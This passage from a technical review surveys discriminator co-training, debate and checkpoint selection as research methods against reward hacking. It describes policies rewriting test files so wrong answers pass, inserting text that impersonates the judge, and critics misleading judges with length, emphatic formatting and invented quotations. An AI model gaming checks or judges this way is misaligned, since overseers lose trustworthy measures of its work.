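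Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much harm the false labels do. Their agents followed instructions in BabyAI, another simulated grid world, and received the discriminator's reward at the end of each episode. As a diagnostic, the researchers used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never received the true reward, so any improvement came from better labels.

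They also developed a method that doesn't need the true reward. It pairs each of the agent's episodes with a different, randomly chosen instruction and adds the pair to the discriminator's negative examples. If the agent correctly went to the yellow key, it almost certainly didn't "go to the red ball", so the negative label is accurate. A second discriminator learns to tell complete demonstrations from incomplete ones, and the agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' scores.

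The table gives success rates, in per cent, with the smallest sets of demonstrations. These contained about 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations, a sixty-fourth of what plain copying needed to solve each task:

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object in a given place | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 67.3 | 65.2 | 26.8 |
| Standard adversarial imitation | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
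| Successes removed using the true reward | 99.5 | 98.2 | 66.7 |
| Swapped instructions and second discriminator | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |

Removing the false labels made a very large difference. The labels mattered less with the full sets of demonstrations, where the standard method reached 94.9% to 98.7%, but plain copying did even better. Swapping instructions requires a task with several possible goals, so for a single goal, Żołna and colleagues trained the agent on a wider family of tasks that included it.

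One of their variants avoided false negatives by training the discriminator only on demonstrations, paired with either the right instruction or a wrong one. With the full set of demonstrations, the agent succeeded at putting objects together only 53.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the standard method. The researchers think the agent exploited the discriminator, which had not been trained on the agent's behaviour. Adding the second discriminator raised success to 99.6%. However, the same variant reached 91.0% and 97.9% with fewer demonstrations, which is hard to explain, so exploitation is only a likely cause.

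### Co-training in mathematics

Two systems from 2025 use co-training specifically to reduce reward hacking. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains small language models to solve mathematics problems. Its reward model reads the problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is right. At every training step, the reward model also learns from new pairs of right and wrong solutions. Each right solution is one the policy wrote and a rule-based checker accepted. A language model then rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, producing the wrong solution for the pair.

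The checker is suitable for choosing correct solutions because it seldom accepts a wrong one. On a test set, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct (345 of 360). But it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions (345 of 549), because it has trouble with answers in unusual formats.

The average accuracy on five mathematics tests was:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
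| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |

(The paper prints averages of 54.9 and 38.9 for the first two Qwen results, but its scores on the individual tests give 54.6 and 29.2.)

Training against the frozen reward model left both policies much worse than before. For the Qwen policy, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while accuracy on one of the tests dropped. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

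On a fixed test set, the frozen reward model had an accuracy of 89.4%, and the updated one stayed at around 89.7% throughout training. As with Liu and colleagues' judges, accuracy on a fixed set poorly predicted what would happen when a policy trained against the model.

Cooper creates its negatives by rewriting correct solutions, so unlike in the hovering example, the policy's exploits don't become negatives. Hong and colleagues argue that the reward model's changing decision boundaries close off ways to exploit it. Training on pairs with different final answers may also keep the score tied to the answer. The results don't show which effect matters more.

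These results also don't show that co-training was necessary. The checker alone came within about half a percentage point of Cooper for both policies, and Cooper itself needs the checker. The experiment is therefore better evidence against freezing this reward model than for choosing co-training over a reliable checker. Another way to combine a checker with a learned reward is to give the policy that reward only when its output passes the check, as Damani and colleagues did with unit tests.

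### Co-training in live music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a co-trained discriminator to keep a policy from exploiting a different learned reward. The policy plays chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Its main reward comes from models that score how well the chords fit the melody. Policies trained on this reward alone tend to repeat a few simple chords, which fit well but make dull music.

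The discriminator is trained to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from sequences in songs, and the policy earns −log(1 − D) on top of the main reward, where D is the discriminator's output. The discriminator easily recognizes repetitive chords, so they lose this extra reward. It doesn't receive the melody, so the policy could fool it with realistic chords that don't fit the tune, but the policy would then lose the main reward.

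Wu and colleagues limit how often they update the discriminator to keep it from overpowering the policy. For the first 200 steps, they update it once for every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the policy's average reward from the discriminator, over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. An output earns a reward of 1.0 when D is about 0.63. The discriminator therefore stays frozen unless the policy fools it often enough. A successful exploit would raise the reward and trigger the retraining that removes it.

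The researchers tested the policy on recorded melodies and with a simulated partner that adapted to its chords. They measured harmony by how often the melody note belonged to the current chord, and diversity by the effective number of distinct chord patterns. On the recorded melodies, an otherwise identical policy without the discriminator had good harmony but less diversity. Adding the discriminator restored diversity while preserving harmony in that test, and improved both with the simulated partner.

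The policy trained without the discriminator already had a KL penalty, a bonus for randomness and a penalty for playing one chord more than four times in a row, but these weren't enough to preserve diversity. The repetition penalty doesn't stop a policy from alternating between two chords. One musician complained that ReaLchords, an earlier system trained with the same kind of reward and repetition penalty, "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

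That comment comes from a study in which 12 experienced musicians played with three systems. The one trained with the discriminator had the highest average rating on all three questions. Musicians rated it significantly higher than ReaLchords on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. But Wu and colleagues had trained ReaLchords on one dataset instead of three and without the bonus for randomness, and they didn't include the otherwise identical policy trained without the discriminator. We therefore can't tell from the ratings how much the discriminator contributed, and the simulations are better evidence of its effect.

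## Which changes to the reward reduce the exploitation?

Co-training makes an exploit less rewarding once the policy has begun to use it. But the discriminator can still rely on the wrong features, and it may never learn to recognize correct work. Damani and colleagues tackle both problems by changing the reward itself. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), rewards an output y to a prompt x with

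R = V(y) × D(φ(y), x).

V is 1 if the output y passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. The function φ reduces y to the features the discriminator receives, and D is the co-trained discriminator's estimate of the probability that those features came from a demonstration. The average reward is therefore the share of outputs that pass the check, multiplied by the average D among those that pass.

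Multiplying the result of the check by the discriminator's part of the reward works only if that part can't be negative. If the log-odds replaced D, a correct bug fix with D = 0.1 would earn −2.2 and a failed one would earn 0, so the policy would do better by failing. The discriminator trains only on policy outputs that pass the check, because its scores for outputs that fail never affect the reward.

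Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

| Task | Automatic check | Demonstrations | What the discriminator reads | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Unit tests | Human fixes | The problem, the faulty program and the fix | Accuracy from 50% to 65% |
| Writing stories | A language model prefers the story to a human's | Popular stories from Reddit | A summary of the story | Win rate from 2% to 22% |
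| Number puzzles | A test file that the policy can edit | Answers by OpenAI's o4-mini | The solution and the test file | True accuracy from 20% to 60% |

For bug fixing, training on the check alone was about as accurate as VARL, but it produced the wholesale rewrites described earlier, while VARL's edits stayed about as small as human ones. For stories, training on the check alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. The check for stories is a learned judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which a policy could exploit, so the researchers measured the win rates using a stronger model, GPT-5.5, with different instructions.

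### A test that the policy can edit

The puzzles from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) are the most direct test of reward hacking. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with (54/2) + 29. The model returns two files, its solution and the program that tests it. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but it can rewrite the test so that a wrong answer passes. The training reward comes from the returned test, and the gold reward comes from the original. The hack rate is the difference between the average training reward and the average gold reward.

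Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate o4-mini's answers, a tenth of which included tampering with the test. When they then used the test file the model returned as the only reward, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the file instead. With VARL, true accuracy rose to 60%, nearly as high as when they used the original test as the reward. Tampering rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. The researchers think that once tampering was common, the discriminator learned to identify it as the policy's output and stopped rewarding it, as in the example of the hovering robot.

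The final hack rate of 1% is lower than the theory predicts. Since 10% of the demonstrations included tampering with the test, an ideal discriminator would have rewarded the policy for tampering until it did so 10% of the time, as with the robot operator who missed the box in 10% of the recordings. Perhaps the policy tampered in a different way from o4-mini, so the discriminator could tell them apart. The old outputs among the negatives may also have helped. VARL draws half of the negatives from the latest passing answers and half from a random sample of all passing answers since training began, so some of the tampering from around step 30 can stay in the data for the rest of the run. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

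When the reward was the discriminator's score alone, without the check, the policy rarely tampered but barely improved at the puzzles. An expression that comes to 55 looks much like one that comes to 56, so a discriminator that has learned what o4-mini's answers look like may give both a high score. On stories, the discriminator's score alone raised the win rate only slightly.

VARL also depends on good demonstrations. Damani and colleagues caution that it won't always prevent reward hacking, but say the discriminator can discourage hacking when the demonstrations show the desired behaviour. If most of the demonstrations had shown tampering with the test, the discriminator would probably have encouraged tampering.

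### Why a KL penalty missed the hack

A common way to keep a policy close to its demonstrations is to train it to imitate them first, then add a KL penalty for moving away from the imitating model. Damani and colleagues tried this on the puzzles with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The hack rate was above 96% at every weight.

They attribute this to the penalty working on one token at a time, while tampering is a property of the whole answer. A tampered answer can reuse most of an honest answer's tokens and code patterns, so the total KL divergence stays low. The discriminator receives the complete files and can detect that the test has changed.

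The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the imitating model can't solve a certain puzzle and tampers with the test in 1% of its attempts. A policy that always tampers, choosing among the same tampered answers as before, has a KL divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6 from the imitating model. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046, while tampering earns a reward of 1. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original odds of tampering by e^(1/weight). Even at a weight of 0.2, twenty times the largest tested, the odds would rise from 1 in 99 to about 3 to 2.

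A stronger penalty also holds back useful changes. On the story task, increasing the penalty's weight made the stories somewhat more human-like but limited the gain in win rate. Even at the largest weight, the stories were less human-like than VARL's.

### Multiplying or adding the two scores

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the result of the check. Adding them worked about as well as multiplying them on bug fixing, but much worse on the puzzles.

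An invented example shows why. Suppose the discriminator has learned to recognize tampering and gives it D = 0.05, while every honest answer gets D = 0.5, whether it is right or wrong. The policy solves 20% of the puzzles when it tries:

| Answer | V × D | V + D |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered test | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Honest and correct | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average honest attempt | 0.10 | 0.70 |

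With addition, tampering earns more than an honest attempt until the policy can solve 55% of the puzzles, because a low discriminator score removes only the discriminator's part of the reward. With multiplication, that threshold falls to 10%. On a puzzle that the policy never solves, tampering still earns 0.05 while an honest attempt earns nothing, and this advantage disappears only as D for tampering approaches zero.

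Bug fixing is less sensitive to the choice of reward because the test score and the discriminator's score don't conflict in the same way. A small edit can pass the tests and look human-written, and the discriminator's score rises gradually as edits get smaller.

Multiplication also removes the need to choose a weight for each score, but it requires a check, which many tasks don't have. Correct work that the check rejects would earn nothing, however much it resembled the demonstrations, and Hong and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 37% of correct solutions.

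### What the discriminator reads

In the story experiment, the discriminator read summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead of the stories. Each summary described the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, training became less stable, and the judge's reward was lower.

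A co-trained discriminator can easily cause such swings. If the policy's stories are too short, the discriminator rewards length, and the policy may start writing stories that are too long. Excess length then identifies a story as the policy's, so the discriminator starts to reward short stories. The policy can keep changing the length of its stories in this way without its plots getting any better.

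Summaries remove much of this distraction, similar to how Żołna and colleagues' constraint made a robot's discriminator ignore irrelevant objects. But somebody has to choose what the summary contains, and anything left out can't affect the discriminator's score. On the puzzles, the discriminator read both files. If it had read only the solution file, it couldn't have detected a change to the test.

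Using a language model to summarize the story adds another learned component to the reward. The summarizer here is asked to assess the story's structure and originality as well as describe it, so a policy could in principle learn to write stories that get flattering summaries.

Damani and colleagues say that choosing features isn't strictly necessary. For bug fixing and the puzzles, they only removed the model's reasoning and gave the discriminator the finished code. The choice matters most when the raw output contains an easy giveaway such as length. To make VARL more stable, they stop updating the discriminator when its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs reaches 80%, among other engineering measures. They say these measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

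### Regularizing the discriminator

Regularization makes a discriminator less able to fit fine details, and nobody has to specify which details are irrelevant. In the largest comparison, Orsini and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks to test many design choices, including seven ways of regularizing the discriminator.

Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of the network can magnify a difference between two inputs, worked best overall. Three other methods came close behind:

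- a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the score
- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training
- weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero

The last two surprised Orsini and colleagues, who hadn't seen these standard tools for training ordinary classifiers used in adversarial imitation.

On the four easiest tasks, all simulated walking or running, agents did very well without explicit regularization. Regularization helped more with a humanoid body and with a robot hand that had to open a door or hammer a nail, and it helped most when the hand learned from human demonstrations. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, Xu and Denil's corrected loss, which counts a fixed share of the robot's behaviour as good, beat spectral normalization.

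Slowing the discriminator's learning had a similar effect. Without regularization inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Some of the benefit credited to a regularizer may therefore come from keeping the discriminator from learning too fast.

These results show how well the agents imitated, but they don't measure reward hacking separately. Orsini and colleagues measured the true reward averaged over training, which rises when a policy exploits fewer errors in the learned reward, but also when the learned reward is more informative. They also used the true reward to compare settings, so a developer without a true reward would need another way to choose the type and strength of regularization.

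### Adding real but poor examples

A discriminator that compares only real and generated examples learns what real examples look like, but not which of them are good. To address this, *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) added a third group: real videos labeled as low quality for reasons such as static or unstable motion.

The policy is a text-to-video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward model scores the generator's compressed internal version of a video, so the actual frames don't have to be produced. When the reward model was frozen and nothing else constrained the generator, the videos blurred by about step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Continued training on real videos slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while the share of videos with substantial movement fell from 68% to 28%.

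CoRe retrains the reward model on the generator's latest videos. For each prompt it compares a good real video, a poor real video and a generated one, with the loss

−log σ(good − generated) − 0.5 × log σ(good − poor),

where each word stands for that video's score. The first term is the pairwise loss that Ye and colleagues use for text. If the generator comes to match the good videos, this term no longer gives the reward model anything to learn. The second term still teaches it to score good videos above poor ones.

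CoRe also limits the generator's reward by no longer rewarding a video once its score equals that of the good real video for the same prompt, which happened in 44% of the generator's updates. Ordinary co-training instead trains the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9. The reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached that target and the reward kept pushing it to change. CoRe adds a term that pulls the generated video's internal features towards those of the real one.

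Co-training with the fixed target eventually failed. In two runs with different learning rates, the share of moving videos rose above 80%, then fell to 17% by step 450 in one and 19% by step 750 in the other. Some quality measures improved during the collapse because almost static videos score well on consistency between frames.

Su and colleagues then trained three versions from the same starting point to see which changes helped. The share of moving videos was 57% with the fixed target, 69% with the limit on the reward, and 82% or 85% with the limit and the feature term, depending on the term's weight. (The paper's main results list 87% for CoRe at the same step, which matches neither figure in its appendix.) On VBench, a standard set of video tests, the total score rose slightly, from 83.96 before training to 84.92, but image quality declined.

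It is hard to tell how much the poor examples contributed. Su and colleagues describe the co-trained runs as differing only in the generator's objective, which suggests that the runs that collapsed had the poor examples too. If so, these examples weren't enough on their own to prevent collapse. The evidence for lasting stability is also limited, because the reported CoRe results end at step 600, before the step by which the slower run had collapsed.

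This method requires labelled failures. Su and colleagues could use an existing set of video pairs in which one video is preferred to the other, but many tasks have no such collection. Recordings of robot demonstrations, for example, often contain only successes. The reward model also learns only about the faults present in the labelled failures, so a policy can still find a new one.

### Giving the judge an opponent's argument

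The judge can also stay frozen if it gets better information about each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using language models that solve competition-style mathematics problems. The reward comes from another language model, which judges whether the final answer is correct without access to the true answer. The setup uses no demonstrations or discriminator.

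In the debate version, one player, Alice, writes a solution, and a second player, Bob, writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice is right. If six votes are in her favor, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. Each player can reason before writing, but neither the judge nor the other player sees this reasoning.

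The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the policy was a stronger model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The policy began slightly below the judge's own ability at the problems but soon overtook it. The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy, and as the reward only in a separate run for comparison:

| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
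| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, but with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the true answers for much longer. Alice didn't develop the same tricks, but still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

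Part of the difference could come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. If training were four times slower, a habit that took hold 30% of the way through the ordinary run would need 120% of the debate run, so the run would end before it appeared. But Alice seemed to stop improving against earlier and later versions of Bob after about 40% of training, and accuracy levelled off at around the same time. This suggests debate did more than slow the policy down.

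### How the opponent can exploit the judge

Bob has an incentive to win even when Alice is right. In early experiments, Bob's critiques became very long and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two of the researchers, report in a blog post about the paper that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but a limit leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake.

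Asking Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. In one version, the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticize only important errors. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later, and ended up with the same nitpicking as when the prompt asked for the strongest case against Alice. Training also overrode the prompt when it told Alice to give wrong answers, and accuracy still rose to about its usual peak.

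Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because only Alice's first answer is used after training. Bob's role is to attack that answer as hard as possible, like a lawyer arguing one side. They are less comfortable with the bold type, capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" errors that Bob used to sway the judge. If the judge responds to style, Bob may win without finding a real mistake.

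An independent experiment with a similar setup supports this concern (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the models in that experiment already solved most of the problems before training, which may explain part of the difference from their own results.

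More rounds of argument may help a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened theirs by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the normal judge, for which a reply made no difference. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also found that more rounds helped where answers had started to exploit the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from replies, but its critic could agree with the solution, so the two sides weren't always opponents.

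The evidence is also divided on whether the critic has to keep learning. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Gould and colleagues found that improving answers against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. However, they selected the best of several answers instead of training the models, which usually exploits a critic's weaknesses less than a long training run does.

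Debate needs neither demonstrations nor an automatic check, but the judge must be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. Bob learned only slowly to persuade this judge of the correct verdict, even with the true answers as a guide, although the same model learned to recognize correct solutions reasonably well. The researchers also had true answers to measure accuracy against while they worked out the rules of the debate. Without such answers, as in open-ended research, a developer might not notice that the critic had started winning by fooling the judge.

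## Why is a high discriminator score a poor reason to choose a checkpoint?

None of these remedies guarantees that the last version of a policy is its best, so a developer who has saved fifty checkpoints has to decide which one to keep. Keeping the one with the highest discriminator score is often a bad choice, even when the discriminator was good enough to train the policy. It looks like the natural choice because the discriminator has usually scored all the checkpoints already.

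### Every checkpoint has its own discriminator

Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints of a block-moving robot, along with the co-trained discriminator at each of those moments. The scores below are invented averages of D over many attempts, and the developer can't see the last column:

| Checkpoint | Score from the discriminator of its own time | Score from the last discriminator | True success rate |
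|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 60% |
| B (middle) | 0.62 | 0.05 | 10% |
| C (last) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 40% |

Checkpoint B has the highest score in the training log because the robot had just learned to hover over the box and the discriminator had not yet trained on images of hovering. Rescoring all three checkpoints with the last discriminator makes their scores comparable and corrects B's inflated score, but C then scores highest, so neither method selects A, the best checkpoint.

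B's score should have been a warning, because an ideal discriminator never gives the policy it was trained on an average above one half. That average is the sum of q × p/(p + q) over all outputs, where p and q are an output's probabilities among the demonstrations and among the policy's outputs. For any two positive numbers, pq/(p + q) is at most (p + q)/4. Since p and q each sum to 1 over all outputs, the average is at most (1 + 1)/4, or one half. An average of 0.62 over many attempts therefore means that the discriminator has fallen behind the policy, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest score tends to select such moments.

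Something similar could have happened in Ma and colleagues' run without the pool of old responses, where the discriminator's accuracy briefly fell below 50% several times. A developer who kept the student that most often outscored its teacher would have chosen a checkpoint from the lowest of these dips. But a student with 7 or 8 billion parameters is unlikely to have briefly become better than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat.

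The last discriminator scores C higher than A because training has just adjusted C, but never A, to raise the score from this discriminator or one a few updates older. The discriminator has also had all the updates since A to learn to identify A's behavior as the agent's, including by features that don't matter for the task. Suppose A's arm jerks slightly as it moves. Later policies lost the jerk because it lowered their reward, and the last discriminator still scores jerky movement low. If it gives A's successes 0.30 and A's failures 0.05, A averages 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. C moves smoothly, so even its failures might score 0.40, which is higher than A's successes. If C's successes score 0.60, C averages 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.48.

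The discriminator need not favour the latest policy, C, because its latest negatives come from C, and training on them pushes C's score down. Without jerk, and if all successes looked the same, an ideal discriminator trained on C would give a success 1/(1 + 0.4) = 0.71 and a failure 0. A would then score 0.43, B 0.07 and C 0.29, which is the right order. The last discriminator gets the order wrong in the table because it relies on features other than success, as real discriminators often do.

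The loss used to train pairwise discriminators for language models doesn't fix the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, so the constant can change from one update to the next. The average score in the log could therefore rise by three points without any answer improving. Subtracting the score of the teacher's answer to the same prompt removes the constant, but it doesn't make scores from different discriminators comparable.

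Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, warn that comparing adversarial rewards between runs, or between points in one run, might mislead for this reason. In their large experiment, total discriminator reward was a poor guide to which policy to keep.

### What a score near one half can mean

C's score of 0.48 doesn't by itself show that training is nearly finished. A policy that matches the demonstrations perfectly gets D = 1/2 everywhere, but so does any policy scored by a discriminator that has learned nothing, like the untrained one that Kostrikov and colleagues used on the one-legged robot.

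Even a well-trained discriminator can lack the information it needs, for example when the camera doesn't show the inside of the box. A robot that always hovers and one that always puts the block in then each get 0.50 from the discriminator co-trained with it.

A developer can test whether the discriminator has failed completely by scoring outputs known to be bad, such as the untrained robot's, and demonstrations kept out of training. If everything gets about one half, the discriminator is useless. But a discriminator with the camera problem could pass this test. The untrained robot's arm isn't over the box, so the discriminator can correctly give those images a low score without any information about the block.

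Low scores are ambiguous too. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that the optimal discriminator perfectly separates two distributions when they don't overlap, or when each occupies only a thin slice of the space of possible outputs. It then gives the policy's outputs a score of 0, however close they are to the demonstrations. A robot that does everything right but has a gripper of the wrong colour would score no better than one that moves at random.

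The score depends on how thoroughly the developer trained the discriminator as well as on the policy. Arjovsky and Bottou held an image generator fixed and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. As the discriminator trained, the gradient available to the generator shrank quickly, in one case by a factor of about 100,000 after 4,000 discriminator updates.

### The same problem in image generation

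Researchers who trained image generators faced this problem years before anyone trained language models with discriminators. A generator's loss measured how well it did against its current discriminator, so people had to look at the pictures to tell whether the pictures were improving.

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky and colleagues (2017) compared the discriminator's loss with the quality of generated pictures. They converted the loss into an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated pictures of bedrooms, which should fall as the generated pictures improve. With one generator, the estimate rose or stayed the same as the pictures got better. When both networks were of a simpler kind, the estimate went up and down regardless of picture quality. The estimate often stayed near its maximum of log 2, which means the discriminator could tell real from generated pictures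 almost perfectly. Plotting the generator's loss instead led to the same conclusion.

Their alternative replaces the discriminator with a critic, whose score has no fixed upper limit but can't change too sharply between similar inputs. The gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated pictures estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if every real output is 0 and every generated output is θ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 whether θ is 10 or 0.1, because an ideal discriminator separates the two perfectly in both cases. The Wasserstein distance falls from 10 to 0.1, so it shows progress.

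In their experiments, this estimate tracked the visual quality of the pictures for three combinations of networks. In one of the three, training failed, and neither the estimate nor the pictures changed. But the researchers didn't offer the estimate as a way to evaluate finished models. Its scale depends on the critic's architecture, which makes models with different critics hard to compare, and a critic of limited capacity may give an estimate far from the true distance.

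Later work also casts doubt on the explanation. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) argues that the loss of a good Wasserstein GAN usually doesn't approximate the Wasserstein distance well. It also argues that the true distance would be a bad target, because it compares pictures pixel by pixel, unlike a human viewer. The loss may still be useful for monitoring training, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it tracks quality.

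Some researchers stopped relying on the training discriminator for evaluation. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) judged its generators with several measures, including a critic trained separately for that purpose, because no single measure can evaluate such models.

As in image generation, the score measures one changing model against another, so it can stay flat while both improve. The parallel isn't exact, because image generators follow the discriminator's gradient directly, while the policies here learn by reinforcement learning.

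### Selecting for luck

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score favours overrated checkpoints, just as training favours overrated behaviour. This happens even if the developer scores all the checkpoints with one fixed discriminator whose errors are unrelated to checkpoint quality.

Take 50 checkpoints. Measure their true quality on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The discriminator's score is the true quality plus an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and both follow normal distributions. The result of picking the highest score follows in four steps:

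1. Variances of independent quantities add up. The scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their standard deviation is √5, or 2.236.
2. The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.249 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore 2.249 × 2.236, or about 5.0.
3. True quality contributes only 1 of the 5 units of variance. Among checkpoints with a given score, the average true quality is therefore a fifth of that score.
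4. The winner's true quality averages 5.0/5, or about 1.0. The other 4.0 points of its score are error.

A developer who could see true quality would pick a checkpoint with a true quality of about 2.2. Picking by score gives less than half of that, though picking at random gives 0. The main danger at this stage is believing the winning score. A developer who reports 5.0 as the policy's quality overstates it fivefold, an effect known as the winner's curse.

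The winner's true quality depends heavily on the size of the error. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, it would be about 1.6, and with 0.5 it would be about 2.0, close to the best possible. Running more attempts per checkpoint reduces the part of the error that comes from testing on only a few, but it doesn't help when the discriminator consistently overrates what a checkpoint does.

Real checkpoints aren't independent either, because neighbouring ones behave alike. If the 50 checkpoints were equivalent to only ten independent ones, picking by score would give about 0.7 and picking perfectly would give about 1.5.

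### When the worst checkpoints get the best scores

The calculation so far assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. Exploitation breaks that assumption because the same behaviour lowers a checkpoint's true quality and raises its score.

Suppose 10 of the 50 checkpoints exploit the discriminator. Their true quality is on average 2 points lower than that of the other 40, and the discriminator overrates them by an average of 6 points. Their scores therefore average 4, while the other 40 still average 0. The spreads stay the same.

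The best score among the ten exploiters is about 4 + 1.54 × 2.24 = 7.4 on average. Among the forty honest checkpoints it is about 2.16 × 2.24 = 4.8. An exploiter has the highest score about 94% of the time. The average true quality of the chosen checkpoint is:

| How the developer chooses | Independent errors only | Ten exploiters among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | −0.4 |
| By highest score | 1.0 | −1.1 |
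| By true quality | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With exploiters present, choosing by score is worse than drawing a checkpoint out of a hat, although forty good candidates are still there.

An ordinary check of the discriminator could miss this. The correlation between score and true quality is 0.45 among the 40 checkpoints that don't fool the discriminator, but about −0.08 across all 50. A developer who tested a sample of checkpoints by hand might therefore conclude that the score was uninformative but harmless. The score does harm among the highest-scoring checkpoints, and the selection rule chooses only from those.

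*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rubric rewards, which come from scoring an answer against a list of written criteria. In one run, a separate medical benchmark provided the gold score. The training score and the gold score both rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept climbing to 72%. The policy was worse at step 600 than at step 240, and the checkpoint with the highest training score came well after the best one. The gold score fell only a few points in this run, but in a similar run on science questions it fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

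These rewards came from written criteria rather than a discriminator, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with frozen reward models. There too, a developer who chose by training score would have kept a checkpoint from after the peak.

### A hack that came and went

A post from August 2026, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, describes a small experiment in which exploitation seems to have appeared midway through training and then vanished. The policy was a language model with half a billion parameters playing Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a hidden word. After each guess, green marks a letter in the right position and yellow marks a letter that belongs elsewhere. The true reward was higher the sooner the policy found the word.

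The author deliberately wrote a flawed reward so that the model would learn to hack. The reward gave more points for yellow letters than for green ones and added them up over the whole game. A policy that stalled to collect yellow letters could therefore earn about 3.3 points a game, while a fast solver earned about 2.0.

Seven attempts to produce a lasting hack by reinforcement learning failed, but one of them came close:

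| Stage of training | Average turns per game | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Around group 60 of 100 | 5.38 | 2.21 |
| Around group 80 | 6.00 | 2.75 |
| Group 100 | 3.75 | 1.73 |

A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest of these rewards would have kept the one that used all six turns in every game. The final checkpoint's true reward was 0.287, almost as high as the model's 0.297 before this training. Taking the last checkpoint would have been safer in this run, but it would have been a bad rule in the rubric runs.

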